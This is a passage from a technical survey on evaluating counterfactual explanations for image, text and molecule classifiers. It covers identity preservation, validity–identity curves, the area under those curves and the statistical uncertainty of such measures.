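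The task matters even more. On film reviews, embedding similarity was higher than edit closeness for every model and prompt. In one case, Qwen 7B rewrote about half the text and the similarity was still 0.80. On statements, similarity was lower than edit closeness in 23 of 30 cases. Kalyvas and colleagues explain that a model can reverse a review by swapping a few opinion words, while changing what follows from a statement often requires changing who is in it or what they do. In their example, "an animal" becomes "a cat".

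When a film review is changed from negative to positive, its meaning changes in the one respect that matters to the classifier, yet its similarity to the original can stay as high as 0.98. MPNet apparently gives more weight to what a long text is about than to whether the writer liked it. This suits counterfactual reviews fairly well, since the film should stay the same while the verdict changes. On statements, however, the encoder registers the change that the task requires, so the edit that makes a counterfactual valid also lowers its similarity score.

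Larger models had somewhat higher edit closeness, with a rank correlation of 0.32, but the correlation between model size and embedding similarity was 0.16, which could be chance. Model size correlated far more strongly with the flip ratio, at 0.87.

### Changes that leave the embedding alone

An encoder's training determines which information it discards. SimSiam is trained to give the same embedding to randomly altered copies of an image, and the alterations include crops, mirroring and colour shifts. An edit that resembles one of these alterations may therefore hardly lower S³. If a counterfactual for a hair-colour classifier also changes the person's skin tone, S³ could stay high even though the edit fails to preserve the person's identity. A mirrored image might also score well. This is harmless for most purposes, but in a chest X-ray it would put the heart on the wrong side.

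Adversarial edits are a more general problem, because an independent encoder's embedding won't necessarily change much in response to them. Zaher and colleagues found that REVISE flipped 98% of predictions on the animal photographs, more than any other explainer they tested, but they judged all of its outputs in the examples they show to be adversarial.

An explainer that includes the similarity score in its search can also exploit input changes that don't affect the encoder's output. Suppose a linear encoder compresses a 784-pixel digit to 128 numbers. Changes along at least 656 independent directions then leave the code unchanged. If f is also linear and its weights are unrelated to the encoder, about 84% of their squared length (656/784) typically lies in those directions. The explainer can then flip the prediction with an edit only about 9% larger than the smallest possible, at a latent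 distance of 0 and a cosine similarity of 1. Real encoders aren't linear, but they also compress their inputs.

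## When a close counterfactual is no longer the same individual

Suppose Anna and her twin sister look identical except for a mole on Anna's cheek. If an explainer removes the mole from Anna's portrait, it becomes a portrait of her sister, but if it makes Anna thirty years older, with grey hair and lined skin, the portrait still shows Anna. In a greyscale portrait of 256 by 256 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, removing the mole might change 64 pixels by 0.5 each, a total of 32. Ageing her might change 40% of the 65,536 pixels by 0.1 each, a total of about 2,620. By pixel distance, the sister would then be about 80 times closer to the original than the older Anna.

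Distance measures how much an edit changed the input, but not whether the changed features mark the individual. A feature marks an individual if it stays nearly constant in one person but differs between people. Suppose pupil spacing varies by 0.5 mm between photographs of one adult and by 3.5 mm between adults, while hair length varies by 10 cm in one person over the years and by 15 cm between people. One edit widens pupil spacing by 5 mm, and another lengthens the hair by 15 cm. Dividing each change by the spread between people, much as Wachter and colleagues scaled their distance, gives 1.4 and 1.0, so the edits look similar in size. Dividing by the spread within one person gives 10 and 1.5, so only the first edit looks like a change of person.

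Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026), in *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, criticise pixel and perceptual distances, the usual measures for medical images, because they barely increase after a small change to a feature that identifies the patient but penalise a large change that leaves the patient the same. Distances can also grow for reasons unrelated to the prediction or the individual. One version of the explainer by Farid and colleagues produced images nearly twice as far from the originals, by summed pixel difference, as those of DVCE, an older diffusion-based explainer (12,375 against 6,453). Farid and colleagues attribute this to fine detail that the decoder fills in.

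### Matching faces

Researchers who explain face classifiers usually test identity with a face-recognition network, which learns from many photographs of each person to give similar embeddings to photographs of the same person. Face verification accuracy is the share of counterfactuals that such a network matches to their originals. Rodriguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, count a match when the cosine similarity of the two embeddings exceeds 0.5:

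face verification accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[cos(E(xᵢ), E(x'ᵢ)) > 0.5]

Despite the name, a high value is meant to show that the explainer preserves faces, not that the network is accurate. Rodriguez and colleagues also test whether a counterfactual's embedding is closer to its own original than to the other originals. This test gets harder as the set of portraits grows, especially if it includes Anna's sister.

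Jeanneret and colleagues object that face verification accuracy works only for faces, and that a yes/no decision is too coarse for comparing an image with a slightly altered copy of itself. They propose face similarity, the mean cosine similarity without a threshold. Results collected by Zeng and colleagues support the second objection. On the CelebA-HQ smile task, six of the explainer versions they compare have a face verification accuracy of 100.0%, but their face similarity ranges from 0.84 to 0.94. The 0.5 threshold is also lenient. Two random portraits scored 0.265 on Jeanneret and colleagues' face network, so if the networks are comparable, 0.5 is about a third of the way from the score of a random pair to that of an identical pair.

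The yes/no test still finds failures that the mean hides. These are some of the smile results:

| Explainer | Face verification accuracy | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 96.7% | 0.67 |
| TiME | 96.6% | 0.79 |
| LDCE-txt | 99.1% | 0.76 |
| CLEAR | 100.0% | 0.94 |

TiME, which edits portraits with a text-to-image model, has a higher mean face similarity than LDCE-txt, a version of Farid and colleagues' explainer. But 3.4% of its counterfactuals fail to match the originals, compared with 0.9% for LDCE-txt. Most of TiME's portraits are probably very close to their originals, while a few show someone else. Reporting only face similarity would rank TiME above LDCE-txt and hide its higher rate of failed matches.

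Both scores inherit the network's mistakes. *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2023) gives two examples in which a network matched photographs of different people who looked alike. Heat maps of the regions behind these decisions suggest that similar noses and mouths produced the matches. The same network failed to match some photographs of one person when the head had turned. A face network could therefore accept a picture of Anna's sister as Anna and reject a picture of Anna in profile.

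Restoring the original pixels outside an edited region doesn't guarantee that a counterfactual still shows the same person. CLEAR, the explainer by Zeng and colleagues, restores these pixels and, on the smile task, allows changes only in and around the 5% of pixels most relevant to the target class. This keeps the background and most of the face, but the mouth may be one of the features that identify the person.

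It is harder to judge whether a counterfactual preserves identity when it changes age. ACE has lower face similarity on the age task than on the smile task. ACE may change more identifying features when it alters someone's age, or the network may give a lower score to any older face, including a real photograph of the same person decades later. Distinguishing these explanations requires pairs of real photographs of the same person at different ages, to show how similar such photographs normally are.

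### A same-eye test for retinal scans

Posada and colleagues had such pairs in their data from University Hospital Southampton, which contain 43,165 scans of 6,157 eyes from patients with age-related macular degeneration (AMD), a disease of the central retina. Most patients had several scans over up to seven years. The scans show the layers of the retina in cross-section. Eyes differ in subtle features, such as the thickness of the layers and the blood vessels, and AMD affects several of the same layers. Patients are easier to tell apart in chest X-rays, on which researchers developed most medical counterfactual methods, because bones and the outline of the heart identify a patient almost perfectly.

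The study doesn't try to explain a classifier. For each original scan x, it takes a second real scan x* of the same eye and a written description of x*. An editing method then changes x to fit the description, giving x'. The researchers compared three methods, all built on the same medical image generator:

- SDEdit adds noise to x and removes it again while following the description. Its strength setting determines how much noise it adds, and at the maximum almost nothing of x survives.
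- Prompt-to-Prompt finds a sequence of denoising steps that reproduces x, then repeats it with the new description. For some of the steps, it reuses the original links between words and image regions.
- InstructPix2Pix learns from real pairs of scans of the same patient, so its training shows it what changes in an eye and what stays the same.

To test identity, they trained a verifier to judge whether two scans show the same eye. It reached an F1 score of 0.97. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.) They set its threshold on validation data so that it accepted at most 0.1% of pairs from different eyes. A threshold this strict also rejects some genuine pairs, so they counted only cases where the real pair passes:

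eye agreement = (cases where both x* and x' match x) / (cases where x* matches x)

Suppose the verifier matches 80 of 100 real pairs, and in 60 of those 80 cases it also matches the edited scan. The agreement is 60/80 = 0.75. If five more edited scans match among the other 20 cases, dividing by all 100 would give 0.65 and count some of the verifier's errors against the editing method. Using only the 80 matched pairs corrects for this, but it may exclude the eyes that changed most between scans. It also can't stop a near-copy from passing. Unlike a real second scan, an edited scan can share the original's angle and scanner noise, so the verifier may accept it too easily.

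A second classifier predicts the patient's sex from the scan, with an F1 of 0.71. Again the researchers counted only cases where the predictions for x and x* agree, and checked whether the prediction for x' also agrees. Agreement on sex is much weaker evidence that identity was preserved than acceptance by the same-eye verifier. If an editing method replaced every eye with a stranger's, the verifier would accept about 0.1% of the results, but the predicted sex would still agree about half the time.

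Their third measure, image change alignment, compares the edit with the real change. If e is an encoder's embedding,

image change alignment = mean of cos(e(x*) − e(x), e(x') − e(x))

Posada and colleagues reason that real changes preserve identity, so an edit in the same direction probably does too. But the cosine between the edit and the real change ignores how far the edit goes, so a large movement towards the disease can hide a change of identity. Suppose an embedding's first coordinate records the disease and its second records the pattern of blood vessels. If the real change is (3, 0) and the edit is (9, 3), the cosine is 0.95, even though the edit changed the vessel coordinate by as much as the real change moved the disease coordinate. A high cosine is therefore better evidence that the edit added the right disease features than that it preserved the eye's identity.

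For editing success, they used a classifier of AMD stages and a signed attribution score. If g is that classifier's raw score for the stage of x*, the attribution score is

φ = mean of sign(g(x*) − g(x)) · (g(x') − g(x))

The sign makes the score usable when the two real scans are at the same stage. If g falls from 2.0 to 1.5 between the real scans and the edit lowers it from 2.0 to 1.2, the edit scores +0.8 because it moves g in the right direction. Lowering g to −3 would score +5, because the formula doesn't penalise overshooting.

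Finally, four clinically trained readers each looked at 240 pairs of scans and judged whether both scans showed the same eye, without knowing the editing method. The set included 60 pairs for each method and 60 pairs of real scans, and half of the pairs in each group showed the same eye. The readers' agreement was κ = 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they answered "same" about half the time, two readers agreed on about 84% of pairs.

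### Identity loss in the edited eyes

The readers judged that SDEdit's edited scans showed a different eye more often than the same eye. For Prompt-to-Prompt and InstructPix2Pix, their judgments were about as accurate as for pairs of real scans. Yet all three methods produced realistic images and had similar editing success. InstructPix2Pix preserved identity best overall, which makes sense because it is trained on paired scans, though few hospitals have enough of them to train it.

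The readers saw a version of SDEdit whose settings were chosen only for realism and editing success. Posada and colleagues call this edit-focused selection and compare it with balanced selection, which also takes identity into account. Balanced selection led to a lower editing strength for both SDEdit and Prompt-to-Prompt. Agreement on eye and sex improved, as expected when identity scores are used to choose the settings, but realism and editing success barely changed. This suggests that much of the identity loss under edit-focused selection was avoidable.

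Raising the editing strength reduced identity preservation for every method, and even minor edits could cause a large loss. The attribution score rose with strength, but the stage classifier's F1 on the edited scans stayed roughly constant. Posada and colleagues explain the constant F1 by the test set, where only 479 cases (26%) involved a real change of stage. In those cases, F1 rose with strength, so the overall F1 understates the benefit of stronger edits.

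The results come from one private dataset, so other groups can't easily check them or tell whether they apply to other eye diseases. The stage classifier had an F1 of only 0.57 on real scans, which weakens the claims that the methods edited equally well and that the balanced selection had little downside. A classifier that is often wrong can miss real differences between methods. The study also can't show which method preserves identity better at equal strength, because SDEdit's strength setting controls the amount of noise, while InstructPix2Pix's controls how closely the output follows the original image.

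The study also doesn't score the edited scans by pixel or perceptual distance, so it doesn't show directly that scans close to the original by such a measure had lost the patient's identity. It does show that starting from the original scan doesn't guarantee that an edit will preserve the patient's identity. SDEdit, which relies on that starting point, had the most severe identity loss.

### Individuals without a second photograph

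A verifier can learn what distinguishes one person or eye from another because each one appears in many images. Molecules and texts have no comparable verifier, partly because it isn't clear what would count as a second observation of the same individual.

If we ignore the arrangement in space, chemists consider two molecules the same compound when they have the same atoms joined by the same bonds. A classifier that reads only this structure gives identical molecules identical predictions, so every valid counterfactual must be a different compound. We therefore need a weaker definition of sameness, which depends on the purpose. A chemist who is modifying a drug may want to keep its scaffold, the ring system that remains after removing the side groups. In nitrobenzene, removing the nitro group keeps the scaffold, while replacing a ring carbon with nitrogen changes it, although both edits have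 a graph edit distance of 1. Requiring the same scaffold would make no sense on the Benzene dataset, where the purpose of a counterfactual is often to remove the benzene ring.

In a text, changing one word can change the subject. Replacing the title in a film review makes it a review of another film, while rewriting half the sentences may change only the verdict. Programs that compare writing styles can indicate whether two reviews have the same author, but not whether they are about the same film, since one critic reviews many films.

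A general similarity score such as S³ doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't measure whether the counterfactual is still the same individual. For molecules and texts, a more direct approach would be to list what must stay the same before running the explainer, such as a molecule's scaffold or the film and events described in a review, and then report the share of counterfactuals that preserve everything on the list. Choosing what to list is a human judgement, as is deciding that a person remains the same after ageing thirty years.

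### The case against closeness scores

Unlike the work of Posada and colleagues, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* reports neither closeness nor face similarity. It also omits LPIPS, a distance between network features that tracks human judgements of similarity, which Sobieski and Biecek note is widely used as the closeness term in the search itself. The paper argues that closeness rewards many faint changes spread across the image, but that users learn more from one clear change.

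In place of closeness, the paper measures how concentrated the change is. For portraits, a separate network reduces each image to two numbers, blondness and maleness. If Δ is the change in these numbers and d is how many there are,

sparsity = (√d − ‖Δ‖₁ / ‖Δ‖₂) / (√d − 1)

Here ‖Δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes and ‖Δ‖₂ is the length of Δ. An edit that changes only blondness, Δ = (1, 0), scores 1. An edit that changes both equally scores 0, and Δ = (3, 1) scores 0.36.

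The objection to closeness is sound, and the adversarial portrait from the first section is an extreme example of it. But the new measure doesn't test identity. An edit of (0, 1), which changes only the person's apparent sex, also gets a perfect score of 1, although Posada and colleagues treat a change of predicted sex as a sign of lost identity. Like the counterfactual that changed a law student's race, this edit may be useful to an auditor, but it shows someone else. The measure also ignores any change that its two numbers don't capture, so an explainer that turned a dark-haired woman into a blonde stranger could score 1 too.

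The paper's explainer, DiDAE, stores details such as pose, layout and texture separately from the part it edits, so that the output is a counterfactual of the original image rather than a new one. The paper describes this separation as an empirical finding, not a guarantee, and it sometimes fails. In one experiment, a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars relied partly on railway tracks, and edits meant to change only the tracks often recomposed the whole scene. Retraining on these edits still removed 21.6% of the classifier's remaining errors, so the paper's preferred measure, gain, doesn't detect the problem either.

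Face similarity can't show that an explanation is useful, because leaving the portrait unchanged gives a perfect score. It is therefore a poor way to rank explainers, but it should still be reported when an edit is supposed to keep the person the same. The paper reports its sparsity and transfer measures even though they aren't sufficient either.

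## Validity–identity curves: comparing explainers across thresholds

An explainer that returns every portrait unchanged has perfect face similarity, and one that replaces every portrait with a stranger's can have a perfect flip ratio. Neither does well if a counterfactual counts only when it flips the prediction and also stays similar to its own original. Let s(x, x') be a similarity score, such as face similarity or edit closeness, and let τ be the lowest similarity we accept. The share of inputs that meet both conditions is

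V(τ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[f(x'ᵢ) = y'ᵢ and s(xᵢ, x'ᵢ) ≥ τ]

The validity–identity curve plots V(τ) against τ. An input for which the explainer returns nothing counts as a failure at every τ.

The curve never rises as τ increases, because a counterfactual that passes a strict threshold also passes every looser one. If similarity runs from 0 to 1, every output passes the threshold at τ = 0, so V(0) is the flip ratio. Cosine similarity can be negative, so its curve has to start at τ = −1. If a distance replaces the similarity, the condition becomes d(x, x') ≤ t, and the curve rises towards the flip ratio as t increases.

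The explainer that changes nothing has V = 0 at every τ. The one that returns a portrait of a different person starts at V = 1, but its V drops sharply once τ exceeds the similarity of two unrelated portraits. An explainer that produces adversarial examples, however, can keep V close to 1 until τ is almost 1. The curve is only as reliable as its two conditions, but both can be made stricter, for instance by requiring that the explanation also flip the prediction of a surrogate classifier.

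### Ten inputs and two explainers

Suppose explainers A and B each produce a counterfactual for the same ten inputs. A flips nine predictions and B flips six.

| Explainer | Similarity of each counterfactual that flipped |
|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.60, 0.58, 0.55, 0.50, 0.48, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 |
| B | 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85 |

Counting the flips at or above each threshold gives the two curves:

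| τ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V for A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| V for B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Explainer A is ahead up to a similarity threshold of 0.45, and explainer B overtakes it just above 0.48. When similarity must be at least 0.8, A produces a usable counterfactual for one input in ten and B for six in ten, although A's flip ratio is 30 percentage points higher.

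The flip ratio and the mean similarity of the flips (0.54 for A and 0.91 for B) would show that A flips more and B stays closer, but not where the curves cross. An explainer with nine flips, all with similarity 0.54, would match A on both numbers, but its V(0.5) would be 0.9, while A's is 0.5.

In *ExDBSCAN*, Matthews, Zimek and colleagues (2026) plot the same information with the axes swapped. They explain DBSCAN, a program that groups data points by finding dense regions, so a "flip" here moves a point into another cluster. For each method, they sort the queries from the closest counterfactual to the furthest and plot the distance against the cumulative percentage of all queries. Failed queries are not plotted, so each line stops at the method's success rate. If we plotted similarity this way for A and B, A's line would be at 0.95 after 10% of inputs and 0.48 after 60%, while B's would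 be at 0.96 and 0.85. Only A's line would continue to 90%, where it would end at 0.35.

Such a plot makes failures hard to overlook. Matthews and colleagues write that one baseline, DiCE-Surrogate, reaches 100% validity, but then list it among the methods that mostly stay below 50%. The end of its curve shows which claim is right. However, their plots appear to pool 30 datasets, and the number of queries per dataset grows with the square of the number of clusters. A dataset with two clusters contributes 40 queries, and one with ten contributes 1,000. Plotting a separate curve for each dataset, or weighting the datasets equally, would prevent those with the most queries from dominating the result.

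### The area under the curve

It is tempting to reduce each curve to its area. If similarity lies between 0 and 1, this area has a simple meaning. Let vᵢ be 1 if the i-th counterfactual flips the prediction and 0 if it doesn't, and write sᵢ for its similarity. An input that flips adds 1/N to the height of the curve from τ = 0 to τ = sᵢ and nothing after that, so it adds sᵢ/N to the area. An input that doesn't flip adds nothing. Therefore

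∫₀¹ V(τ) dτ = (1/N) · Σᵢ vᵢ · ∫₀¹ 1[sᵢ ≥ τ] dτ = (1/N) · Σᵢ vᵢ · sᵢ

The area is the mean of flip times similarity. For A it is 4.86/10 = 0.486, and for B it is 5.45/10 = 0.545.

B has the larger area, but A is better for anyone who accepts a similarity of 0.4. Explainers that behave very differently can also have equal areas. If explainer C flips the prediction for all ten inputs with a similarity of 0.545 each, its area equals B's. Yet C succeeds on all ten inputs at a threshold of 0.5 and on none at 0.8, while B succeeds on six at both.

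The ranking by area also depends on the scale of the similarity score. The encoder SimSiam gave two unrelated portraits a similarity of 0.43. Suppose an encoder compresses the similarities for the same images into the range from 0.4 to 1, replacing each s with 0.4 + 0.6s. The images stay in the same order and the curves still cross at the same pair of images, but A's area is now 0.652 and B's is 0.567, so A now ranks first. This is because every flip scores at least 0.4 on the compressed scale, however poor the resemblance, and A has more flips.

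One remedy is to measure the area only over thresholds that someone might use. On the original scale, the area over thresholds above τ = 0.5 is 0.068 for A and 0.245 for B. This requires deciding which thresholds matter, but using the full area is also a choice, since it weights thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 equally.

### Dividing by flips or by close outputs

V divides by the number of inputs. If we divided by the number of flips instead, every curve would start at 1 and the plot would no longer show the flip ratio. At τ = 0.8, A would then score 1/9 and B would score 6/6. An explainer that flipped only one prediction in a hundred, with a similarity of 0.99, would have a curve that stayed at 1 up to τ = 0.99.

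A third option is to divide by the number of outputs that pass the similarity threshold, whether or not they flip the prediction. This gives the chance that a close output is valid. But the score then depends on what the failed outputs look like, and it can rise when they get worse. Suppose B's four failures are nearly unchanged images with a similarity of 0.99. All ten of its outputs pass a threshold of 0.8 and six of them flip the prediction, so B scores 0.6. If the failures are instead ruined images with a similarity of 0.3, only the six successful outputs pass, and B scores 1.

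Hansen, Pegios and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Counterfactual Explainable AI via Latent Space Traversal*, use this third form to compare ways of editing molecules.

### A latent search on three sets of molecules

Their explainer uses a variational autoencoder, which is an autoencoder trained so that its codes follow a bell-shaped distribution and random codes decode to plausible graphs. Renumbering the input's atoms renumbers the output's atoms in the same way, so the two graphs stay aligned. As in Latent-CF, the search starts at the input's code and changes it in small steps. It stops when the prediction first flips or after a fixed number of steps.

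The search also penalizes the size of the code, which pulls the code towards the middle of the latent space rather than towards the original code. The result stays near the original only because the search starts there and stops early.

Hansen and colleagues tested the search on three datasets, in which the classifier predicts whether a molecule is active against HIV (AIDS), causes mutations (Mutagenicity) or acts against cancer (NCI1). They compared it with three simple methods based on the same autoencoder. One decodes a random code and ignores the input. Another returns the training molecule with the target label whose code is nearest to the input's. The last averages the codes of the ten nearest such molecules and decodes the average. They report the graph edit distance, the latent distance, the cosine similarity of the classifier's own embeddings, the flip ratio and the signed confidence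 change. The edit distances and flip ratios were:

| Method | AIDS, distance | AIDS, flips | Mutagenicity, distance | Mutagenicity, flips | NCI1, distance | NCI1, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 63.4 | 0.83 | 65.3 | 0.52 | 59.9 | 0.49 |
| Nearest training molecule | 18.5 | 0.33 | 28.1 | 0.44 | 40.5 | 0.58 |
| Average of ten neighbours | 47.7 | 1.00 | 41.2 | 0.41 | 42.6 | 0.51 |
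| Latent search | 35.8 | 0.98 | 50.6 | 0.92 | 53.1 | 1.00 |

The latent search is the only method that flips over 90% of predictions on all three datasets, but its edits are large. On NCI1, its outputs are 89% as far from the originals as random graphs are. On every dataset, the nearest training molecule, a different real compound, is closer to the original than the search result is. Some of this distance may come from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstructions.

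The other measures mostly agree. On Mutagenicity, the search has a lower cosine similarity than the nearest training molecule (0.10 against 0.59) and a larger confidence change (0.42 against 0.14). On AIDS, the two methods that flip nearly every prediction have negative cosine similarities, which is unsurprising because the embeddings come from the classifier whose prediction has to change.

The AIDS column also shows that a high flip ratio can mean little, since even random graphs flip 83% of predictions. Their confidence change has a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.38, as we would expect if the change were 1 for 83% of inputs and 0 for the rest. The classifier probably puts almost every random graph in one class and 83% of the test molecules in the other.

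The nearest training molecule could have been a much stronger baseline. Hansen and colleagues choose it by its label in the dataset, but the classifier often predicts a different class for it, which is why so few predictions flip. Choosing the nearest molecule that the classifier assigns to the target class would give a flip ratio of 1 by construction, at a somewhat greater distance from the input. The search needs to find counterfactuals closer than that to justify its added complexity.

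We can't determine from the averages which method to prefer on Mutagenicity, because the search flips twice as many predictions as the nearest training molecule does, but at nearly twice the distance. Hansen and colleagues agree that a table isn't enough, so they also plot curves. For each distance limit, they average the validity of all outputs within it, starting at the limit that includes ten outputs. They conclude that the search is competitive on AIDS and better than the alternatives on the other two datasets.

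These curves divide by the number of close outputs, so a method can be high on the left of the plot because of a handful of molecules. Histograms under the curves show how many outputs lie at each distance, and the two have to be multiplied:

V(t) = (share of outputs within t) × (share of those that flip)

As an invented example, suppose 10% of the search's outputs lie within 30 edits and 90% of these flip the prediction, while 60% of the nearest training molecules lie within 30 edits and 40% of these flip it. The search would lead by 0.90 to 0.40 on Hansen and colleagues' plot, but trail by 0.09 to 0.24 when counted over all inputs. A plot of V would rule out this kind of reversal.

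### Choosing a threshold

Whether A or B comes out ahead depends on the threshold, so a paper that reports V at a single τ should fix τ before comparing explainers. It should preferably base τ on real pairs of images, as Posada and colleagues did when they set their verifier's threshold by how many pairs of different eyes it would accept.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, plot the success rate of counterfactuals against a distance threshold t. A counterfactual succeeds if it changes the prediction and lies within distance t of the original. They plot curves for the L1 and L2 pixel distances, LPIPS, and a distance based on SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches.

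The paper's own explainer doesn't use an image generator. It starts from an image that the classifier calls healthy and finds the nearest one that the classifier calls diseased. In the diseased image, it finds a smallest set of pixels that is enough to produce the "diseased" label and whose removal changes that label. It then shifts a patch of the healthy image towards those pixels' values. This succeeded for 85% of brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and for 67% of skin lesion photographs within 0.48.

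On the skin images, the curves cross as the limit loosens. Two explainers based on image generators overtake the patch method, and so does a crude one that pastes the diseased pixels into the healthy image. Kelly and colleagues attribute this to edits that alter most of the original. In their examples, crude pasting replaces the whole lesion. Someone who looked only at flip ratios would choose one of these three methods.

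Each plot ends at the 99th percentile of the distances between images in the dataset. This is a sensible limit for the axis but would be too loose a threshold for accepting counterfactuals, because 99% of pairs of different images fall within it. On brain scans, GANterfactual flipped most predictions, but all its outputs were beyond even this limit by L1 and L2, so its success rate was zero at every threshold plotted for those distances.

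### How wide the error bars should be

At a single threshold, V is a proportion with a standard error of about √(V(1 − V)/N). The 67% on 277 skin images has a 95% interval of about 5.5 percentage points either way. But people search the whole curve for a threshold where one explainer leads, which makes them more likely to find a gap due to chance than if they had fixed one threshold in advance.

A band for the whole curve has to be wider. V(τ) is the share of inputs that score at least τ, if we give each failed input a score below every threshold. For curves of this kind, a standard result called the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality says that the true curve lies within

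√(ln(2/0.05) / (2N)) ≈ 1.36/√N

of the measured one at every τ, with a probability of at least 95%. That is about 8 percentage points for 277 images and 43 for ten.

The formula assumes independent inputs. Kelly and colleagues tested 560 brain images, but each patient contributed between 20 and 88 slices. If all 560 came from the 20% of their 110 patients set aside for testing, they cover only about 22 people. Neighbouring slices of one brain look alike and will often succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives for 560 images. A bootstrap can account for this by drawing whole patients at random, with replacement, and recomputing the curve each time.

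When two explainers are tested on the same inputs, it is better to bootstrap the difference between their curves than to check whether their separate bands overlap, because some inputs are hard for both. Suppose that at τ = 0.8, B also succeeds on the one input where A succeeds. Then only B succeeds on five of the ten inputs, and only A succeeds on none. If the explainers were equally good, a split this lopsided in either direction would occur one time in 16. Ten inputs are therefore too few to be confident that the explainers differ, even when their success rates are 0.1 and 0.6.

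### Filtering outputs and rerunning the explainer

We can produce a validity–identity curve from a single run by filtering, which means taking one set of counterfactuals, raising the threshold and counting how many still pass. Alternatively, we can rerun the explainer with a new constraint at each threshold.

The toy bank shows why the results differ. With λ at 10, the explainer proposes an income of £49,000 for an applicant earning £30,000, a distance of 0.95. If we accept distances only up to 0.8, filtering counts this as a failure. With λ at 2, the same explainer proposes £45,000, which is 0.75 away, and the bank approves. The filtered curve shows what users get at one setting, while rerunning shows what the explainer can do when a user states a limit in advance. A plot that filters one explainer and reruns another therefore favours the one that was rerun.

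Kelly and colleagues' method applies the distance limit during the search. The search shifts a patch's pixel values further and further until the prediction flips or the image reaches the limit. If the image reaches the limit without a flip, the search tries a larger patch. A loose limit therefore allows a drastic change to a small patch to count as a success. Under a stricter limit, the search would move on sooner to a larger patch, where a faint change might flip the prediction at a smaller total distance. Filtering the results of the loose search by distance would miss those counterfactuals. Kelly and colleagues don't state whether they reran the search at each limit.

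When an explainer is rerun at each threshold, a search that involves chance may succeed under a strict limit and fail under a looser one, so measured validity can fall as the limit loosens. Keeping the most similar valid counterfactual for each input across all the runs prevents this, and the resulting curve is never below that of any single run. It also gives the explainer more attempts, so every explainer in the comparison needs the same number of runs.

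### Sweeping the editing strength

Many explainers have no similarity threshold but have a setting for how strongly they edit the input. Researchers can run the explainer at different edit strengths and plot the flip ratio against the average similarity. The plot looks like a validity–identity curve, but a counterfactual doesn't have to meet both conditions to count towards it. Suppose five of ten outputs flip the prediction with a similarity of 0.2, and the other five are unchanged originals with a similarity of 1. The flip ratio is 0.5 and the mean similarity is 0.6, yet no counterfactual is both valid and at least 0.6 similar. If five outputs instead flip the prediction with a similarity of 0.9 and five fail to flip it with a similarity of 0.3, both averages are the same, but half of the inputs have a counterfactual that meets both conditions.

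Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026), in *Counter-DECEIVR*, compare several explainers for deepfake detectors, which classify portraits as real or manipulated. The counterfactual shows what would make the detector accept a fake as real. They argue that comparing explainers at one setting each is unfair, because any explainer can raise its COUT by editing more aggressively. They therefore vary each explainer's editing strength and plot COUT against FID, measured here between the set of original images and the set of counterfactuals.

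They also point out that similarity to the original is best at an intermediate level. A perfect score means that the explainer left the image unchanged, and a very low one means that the edit destroyed it. V excludes unedited images, because their predictions don't flip. But a high curve at the far right of the plot may still indicate adversarial edits.

FID is a strange choice for the other axis if the aim is to measure how well identity is preserved, because it compares two sets of images without pairing them. If an explainer shuffled the 400 portraits in one of these tests so that each person got someone else's, the two sets would be identical and the FID would be 0.

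Ntrougkas and colleagues also give a table with one setting per explainer, the one with the highest COUT at an FID between 10 and 30. They chose this range because they found that counterfactuals within it had visible edits and still preserved identity. Each cell gives COUT and the FID at which it was reached:

| Images and detector | Counter-DECEIVR | Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion | DISC | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
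| FaceForensics++, EfficientNet | 0.815 at 18.7 | 0.437 at 18.7 | 0.189 at 14.3 | −0.095 at 28.0 |
| FaceForensics++, Swin | 0.754 at 20.8 | 0.729 at 19.4 | not tested | −0.089 at 18.8 |
| Celeb-DF, EfficientNet | 0.607 at 20.4 | 0.298 at 27.5 | 0.457 at 12.5 | −0.105 at 21.0 |
| Celeb-DF, Swin | 0.990 at 22.9 | 0.802 at 27.4 | not tested | 0.185 at 12.6 |

In the first row, Counter-DECEIVR and Stable Diffusion have the same FID, so they can be compared directly. In the third, DISC has a lower COUT than Counter-DECEIVR but also a much lower FID, and the table doesn't show which is better at equal FID. The full curves show that Counter-DECEIVR is higher throughout, though DISC comes close to it at low FID. In the second row, Counter-DECEIVR leads Stable Diffusion by only 0.025. Small gaps like this deserve little weight, because Ntrougkas and colleagues had to rebuild DISC and the Stable Diffusion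 method without access to the original code.

At the weakest setting in their sweep, Counter-DECEIVR only encodes and reconstructs the image, and no predictions flip. The flips at stronger settings must therefore come from the edits, not the reconstruction. At the strongest settings, the image generator's biases also start to alter the image. For example, one person loses their glasses, which Ntrougkas and colleagues attribute to the generator and not to anything the detector relies on.

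### More rounds of rewriting

For text, the setting varied can be the number of attempts. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) introduces iFlip, which prompts a language model to rewrite a text and runs the classifier on the result. If the classifier doesn't predict the target class, iFlip gives the language model feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or a written critique, and prompts it to try again. iFlip stops at the first success because further rewriting often undid the flip. With one language model and confidence feedback, removing this stopping rule lowered the flip ratio on news articles from 0.784 to 0.507.

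Wang and colleagues plot the flip ratio against the average embedding similarity after each round. More rounds bring more flips and lower similarity, and the similarity falls faster after the fourth round. They suggest stopping after three or four rounds if staying close to the original is important.

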